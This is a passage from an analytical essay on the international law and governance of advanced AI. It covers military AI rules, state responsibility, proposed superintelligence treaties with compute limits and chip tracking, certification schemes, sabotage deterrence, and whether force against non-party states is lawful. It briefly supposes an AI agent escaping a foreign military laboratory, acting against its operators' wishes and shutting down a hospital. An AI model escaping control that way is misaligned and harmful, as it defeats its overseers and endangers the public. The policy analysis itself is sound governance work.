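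The need for secrecy justifies keeping test results from foreigners, but it doesn't justify having no duty to test. A parliament could require its military laboratories to assess models for loss of control and report to a committee with security clearance, without revealing anything to a rival. The competitive argument is harder to answer, because a state that restrains its own laboratories can't easily check whether others do the same. Checking would require some form of inspection of state projects, which is a subject for the proposed treaties on superintelligence.

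### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies to every state, because all have ratified the 1949 Geneva Conventions and the core rules are also customary law. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these rules already cover autonomous weapons. Complying with them is difficult because someone who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, and so can't easily judge whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

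These rules mostly govern how armed forces use a model, not how they train it. An exception is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires parties to the protocol to check during development whether a new weapon would be illegal. Unlike China and Russia, the United States is not a party, though it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. But each state carries out its own review, and a model that writes code or summarises intelligence may not count as a weapon.

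### Responsibility for harm abroad

A state is legally responsible for what its own organs do. As Stoyanova explains, it is also responsible for what companies do when they exercise public powers on its behalf or act on its instructions or under its control. A military laboratory is an organ of the state, but a state-funded company usually isn't, and funding alone doesn't make the state responsible for the company's conduct. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Contra rebels in Nicaragua did just because it had funded, trained and equipped them, although it was responsible for its own unlawful support.

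If an AI agent escaped from a foreign military laboratory and shut down a hospital in Lisbon, Portugal would have to trace the agent to the laboratory and show that the other state had broken an international obligation. If the laboratory had ignored repeated warnings, Portugal would have a good argument that the state had failed to take proper care. Its case would be less certain if nobody could have foreseen the escape, because no court has decided how these rules apply to an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes.

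A state found responsible must end the breach and repair the harm in full. But the ICJ can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general. Portugal might have to settle for negotiation or countermeasures, such as suspending an obligation it owes the other state.

### Declarations on military AI

Governments have also made political promises about military AI. The American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* of 2023 calls for military AI to comply with international law and remain within a responsible human chain of command. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes that the declaration is not a binding treaty. The other two texts in the table are also non-binding and come from a series of international summits on military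 AI.

| Text | States in support | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| American-led declaration, 2023 | 45 by late 2023 | China |
| Seoul "blueprint for action", 2024 | About 60 | China |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | United States, China |

The count for the American-led declaration comes from the South China Morning Post, and more states may have joined since. The Straits Times reports that some governments were uncomfortable with the more concrete policies in the A Coruña text, which has 20 principles, and that others hesitated because of tensions between the United States and its European allies. Like companies choosing among pledges, states seem more willing to sign texts that commit them to less.

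Talks on a binding agreement have moved slowly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 its parties gave experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

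Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them could have blocked the plan. A binding protocol would apply only to states that accepted it, and only to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. It probably would not cover the French laboratory's model for planning cyberattacks.

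## Proposed treaties on superintelligence and countries that refuse to join

No treaty in force limits how capable an AI model a government or company may build. Researchers have proposed treaties that would, but countries that refuse to join are a bigger problem for these than for the ozone treaty. A single country that built a superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, might endanger everyone, whereas a single country that kept making CFCs would have done limited damage.

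The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. It would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues conceded that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it.

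### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if all its members agreed. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body that tracks chips and proposes changes to the limits. Either country could veto the body's decisions.

| Activity | Rule for parties |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
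| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only approved methods |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s together | Only at declared, monitored sites |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break the last rule by accident. Some near-frontier models that year already used slightly more computing than the 10^24 limit. The largest Chinese training run known in October 2026 used twenty times the limit, so the treaty would now require a much larger reduction.

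Unlike the Council of Europe convention, the draft treaty has no exemption for defence. A military site with more than 16 H100s would need monitoring, though inspectors might rely more on instruments and get less physical access. If a party suspected a hidden project, it could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the treaty's own Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to use their own intelligence services as well.

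### From chip sales to air strikes

The draft puts increasing pressure on a country that stays outside:

1. **Incentives.** Parties can buy AI chips and keep using them under supervision. They may also get security guarantees and access to shared computing.
2. **Export controls.** Parties refuse by default to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to non-parties. Even other fairly modern chips, including the processors in ordinary phones, need the technical body's approval.
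3. **Sanctions.** If a non-party seems to be working towards superintelligence, parties can restrict its trade, freeze its assets, refuse its citizens visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
4. **Disruption.** As a last resort, a party can sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre.

A country outside the treaty could keep some access to AI by renting monitored chips inside a party's territory, although Scher and colleagues suggest that parties could stop this too if necessary.

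The draft calls the last step "Protective Actions." A party taking it must have credible evidence, limit harm to civilians where practical, not annex territory, and explain publicly what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate. In an emergency, however, a single party may act before the Council has considered the evidence. The Council reviews the action later, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably veto a finding against itself.

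The treaty's definitions also make it easier to justify an attack. Under these definitions, parties are to assume that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. If South Korea stayed outside the treaty and a company there trained a weather model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the parties would start by assuming that the company was doing so, although the technical body could have authorised the same run in a party's territory. The treaty also permits action against non-parties "in violation of" its articles, even though those articles don't bind them.

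Taiwan would be an unusual outsider because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is not a party to that treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States.

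### What an outsider could do with 16 chips or 1,000

The danger an outsider poses depends largely on how many chips it has. At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. The table repeats this calculation for larger clusters and for the largest known Chinese run. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how easily authorities could find a cluster of each size.

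| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 99 years | Difficult |
| 100 | 10 months | 16 years | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 19 months | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 weeks | Probably easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6 days | Easy |

The draft gives shorter times, two years for 16 chips and 12 days for 1,000, because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% efficiency. On either estimate, a cluster of 1,000 chips is the most worrying. It can finish a banned run within weeks, and it uses about as much electricity as a thousand American homes, so satellites may not detect it. Finding such a cluster would be even harder in a country outside the treaty, which has no duty to report its chips or admit inspectors.

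The location of chips matters more than which countries have signed. A country with only 16 chips poses little threat for years even if it refuses to sign, while one that signs and hides 1,000 could break the ban in a month. That many chips may already be hidden. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025, and even 1% of the lower figure would be enough for a banned training run.

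*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Very few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could count the chips before any went missing. Export controls that keep chips in a few countries also reduce the number of governments that must cooperate.

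Tracking is weaker against distributed training, in which several small data centres work together on one model. An outsider might spread 5,000 chips over many ordinary buildings. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can move in and out of each group of chips, so that the chips could still run models for users but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Imposing this limit requires physical access, so it could work in countries that have joined the treaty but not in a hostile country that has not.

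Better training methods would also make small clusters more dangerous. The computing needed to reach a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If this continued for four years, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^22, and 16 chips could train it in about three weeks. The draft therefore bans research that makes training much more efficient, but the ban applies only in countries that have joined. If researchers elsewhere published such a method, anyone trying to break the rules could do more with each chip outside monitored sites.

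An outsider could also start from an existing open-weight model. Sixteen H100s could add 10^23 FLOP of training in about six months. Smaller models would fit easily in the chips' combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, but the largest would be a problem, since a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

### Leaving the treaty when an outsider catches up

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to win over or suppress nearly all other potential developers. Finke, writing in July 2026, deliberately assumes a more pessimistic case in which NATO's members and China sign an agreement limiting training, but some states stay outside it. Those states have much less capability than the leaders, but enough to matter. The parties in this scenario also can't switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their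 reputations.

In this scenario, an outsider that caught up would give the parties a reason to leave. Finke thinks they could rely on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows withdrawal after some fundamental changes of circumstances. This argument looks weak because Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and they could hardly claim not to have thought about outsiders. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to end a dam treaty on this ground and said the rule should apply only in exceptional cases.

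An exit clause would be safer. Finke recommends letting a party leave if extraordinary events require it, on four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest developer took to build a frontier data centre. There is a precedent for leaving because of outsiders. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002 partly because of the threat of missile attacks by "rogue states", which were not parties. Finke's agreement would otherwise last five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on the answer, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

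Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines in that time. A country that left because an outsider was catching up would therefore lack the hardware to compete. Parties to Finke's agreement can respond to a determined outsider by racing it, which defeats the agreement's purpose. Scher and colleagues' draft would instead require its parties to stop the outsider, which could mean war.

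### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a less forceful design. A new International AI Organization would certify whether each country's AI rules and enforcement met minimum standards, but would not certify companies or individual AI projects. The closest existing model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It has blacklisted Iran and North Korea, although neither is a member, and foreign banks avoid business with both partly because of the blacklisting.

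*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, explains how an international regime could begin with only a few major countries. To be certified, a country might have to ban imports of goods containing AI from uncertified countries and stop selling AI chips to those countries. If South Korea stayed outside, its phone makers would lose customers and its data centres would lose suppliers, so its government would have a reason to seek certification. As with the ozone treaty's trade ban, the pressure would depend on which countries had already joined.

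The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can't tell from inspecting a phone whether an uncertified AI model wrote its software or designed its battery. Because so many companies now use AI, a strict ban could cover most of a country's exports, while a narrow one would put little pressure on that country. Free open-weight models don't pass through customs. The chip ban avoids these problems and could work without the import ban.

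Certification could also reward countries for good laws that they don't enforce. Trager and colleagues would withhold certification from such countries, but someone would have to check enforcement, and large exporters would press for lenient decisions. The proposal excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes, so a country could stay certified while its army trained a system more dangerous than any product the rules had kept off the market.

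### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system that doesn't depend on anyone joining a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no country would try. The sabotage could begin covertly and progress to open cyberattacks, with missile strikes as a last resort.

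Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that states may by default end up threatening to sabotage each other's AI development, and compare this to American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. Such a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. The United States could probably threaten a small outsider this way, but the outsider could not credibly threaten it back.

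The most detailed criticism, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that counting chips and data centres can lead a country to overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. American officials might order an attack because they saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or they might miss a new algorithm that needed few chips, much as DeepSeek's 2025 model surprised them. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it. Spying could itself cause a crisis, because the secrets that reveal a rival's progress would also help the spying country copy it.

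Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose a rival makes a bid in 2% of years. If spies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years, they will raise a correct alarm in 1.8% of all years and a false one in 9.8%. About 85% of alarms would be false, and each false one could lead to an attack on a nuclear power.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the further problem that AI may make data centres much harder to hack or sabotage secretly, which would leave missiles as the only threat. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. This is a good argument for hotlines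 and agreed warning signs, but a less convincing one for relying on sabotage if a treaty with inspections is possible, since inspectors could clear up some false alarms.

### How the designs would treat the four test developers

The table assumes that the United States takes part in each design, while Singapore, South Korea and the military laboratory's government stay outside.

| Developer | Draft treaty | Certification | Threatened sabotage |
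|---|---|---|---|
| Texas laboratory | Bound by the American law that carries out the treaty | Bound by American law that meets the standards | A target if a rival thinks it is close to superintelligence |
| Singapore firm | No new chips, but may rent monitored ones | Loses chips and customers in certified countries | Safe unless its models are unusually capable |
| Seoul institute | No new chips, but its published weights remain | The same, since downloads avoid customs | Probably too small to attack |
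| Military laboratory | No chips, then sanctions and possibly an attack | No standards to meet, but the chip ban would affect it | A likely target |

The draft treaty and the sabotage threat could both stop a state developer that refuses to cooperate, but only through force or the threat of it. Sabotage also does nothing to make ordinary developers safer, because the Singapore firm could skip all its safety tests without any government considering it worth a cyberattack.

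### Whether coercing a non-party is lawful

Unless they have promised otherwise, countries may cut aid to a state that stays out of a treaty, deny its officials visas and refuse to sell it chips. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua broke a friendship treaty between the two countries but not the customary rule against intervention. An embargo on AI chips might likewise be lawful under customary law but break a trade agreement.

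A country may suspend a trade agreement or freeze a foreign government's assets as a countermeasure only if the other country has first broken international law. A country that has not joined a treaty does not break it by training a model that the treaty bans.

The coalition would have to find a duty that the outsider already owed. It could invoke the customary duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a second possibility, arguing that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, based partly on the right to life. If courts accepted this, a government that let its companies take extreme risks might already be breaking the law. But neither duty clearly forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and countermeasures can never include military force.

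**Self-defence.** The UN Charter forbids force between states, with two main exceptions, self-defence and authorisation by the Security Council. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper on the law of cyberattacks, sets out both and adds that force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. A cyberattack that made chips overheat and burn would probably count as force, but states have not agreed whether quietly corrupting a training run would.

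The draft treaty relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and says self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Article 51 refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack, and its developer may intend no harm. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 because it feared a future bomb, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but while those strikes show that governments will sometimes use pre-emptive force, they do not show that the law allows it.

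The treaty can't fix the problem by declaring Protective Actions lawful. The parties can agree not to call a strike aggression, but their agreement doesn't bind a country outside the treaty, which could claim self-defence if bombed and ask its allies to help. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The draft's claim that a country remains subject to Protective Actions after leaving is also weak, because any consent it gave by joining would normally end when it left.

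**Security Council authorisation** is the soundest legal route to force. The Council can act against a threat to the peace before anyone has attacked, and it can authorise a blockade that would be unlawful if one country imposed it alone. If the United States and China led the coalition, two of the five permanent members would probably not use their vetoes. The coalition could then hope for authorisation against a small, isolated outsider, but not against Russia or a country that Russia chose to protect. The draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps that should normally come before an attack, but it doesn't require the Council's approval.

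### The moral argument for binding those who never agreed

Even if the law doesn't permit force, its supporters might say that the law should change. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence built in any country could kill people in every country.
2. Most of those people have not agreed to take that risk.
3. People may prevent others from imposing a grave risk on them, whether or not the others have accepted a rule against it.
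4. Milder measures, such as persuasion and payment, will not always be enough.
5. Other countries may therefore force an outsider to obey limits it never accepted.

The strongest part of the argument is that a country's refusal to join doesn't leave everyone free to choose. Either the country goes ahead with superintelligence and overrides the wishes of billions of people who don't want the risk, or they stop it and override its wishes. A country can't escape the ban just by refusing to agree to it, any more than a drunk driver can escape a ban on drunk driving that way.

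Unlike the driver, states are legally equal and have no government above them. If a coalition could bind outsiders whenever it saw a grave danger, a powerful country could call almost any rival's technology a grave danger. Supporters can reply that sovereignty has never included a right to do serious harm to neighbouring states. In 1941, for example, an international tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that damaged farms in the United States. But Canada had agreed to the tribunal, which examined evidence of actual damage. The case supports a duty not to harm neighbours much better than it supports a right for those neighbours to attack the source of the harm.

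Under the draft, the United States and China would write the rules. They have built most of the riskiest models and together have about a fifth of the world's people. The Executive Council could amend the treaty for every party without asking the others. A government in India or Brazil could fairly ask why the countries that created the danger should decide who else may use the technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has drawn a similar complaint for decades.

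One reply is that the two countries would give up the most. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI. Another reply is that an unfair rule against a real danger may still be better than no rule. Both replies have some merit, but neither is a reason to deny the other parties a vote on amendments. The drafters made that choice for speed and could change it without weakening the limits on training.

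**Uncertain risk.** The first premise is also disputed. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, but others consider it far lower. The risk from any single training run is smaller. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none had caused a catastrophe.

Supporters can reply that even a small chance of extinction outweighs a great deal of other harm. Suppose an air strike has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills a million people, an expected loss of 50,000 lives. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the strike would save lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 160,000. But nobody can measure a probability that small, so a strike on nearly any suspicious data centre could seem justified. The same reasoning would also justify the outsider's allies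 striking first to prevent the war.

The fourth premise matters most in practice, because how much evidence a coalition needs should depend on what it plans to do. Refusing to sell chips kills nobody directly, and the coalition can reverse that decision if its suspicion turns out to be wrong, but it can't undo the deaths caused by a strike on a staffed data centre. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* relies on the right to life, which also forbids arbitrary killing, and it notes that lethal force outside war is typically lawful only against an imminent threat to life. A model that might become dangerous after two more years of research is not an imminent threat, however large the eventual harm might be.
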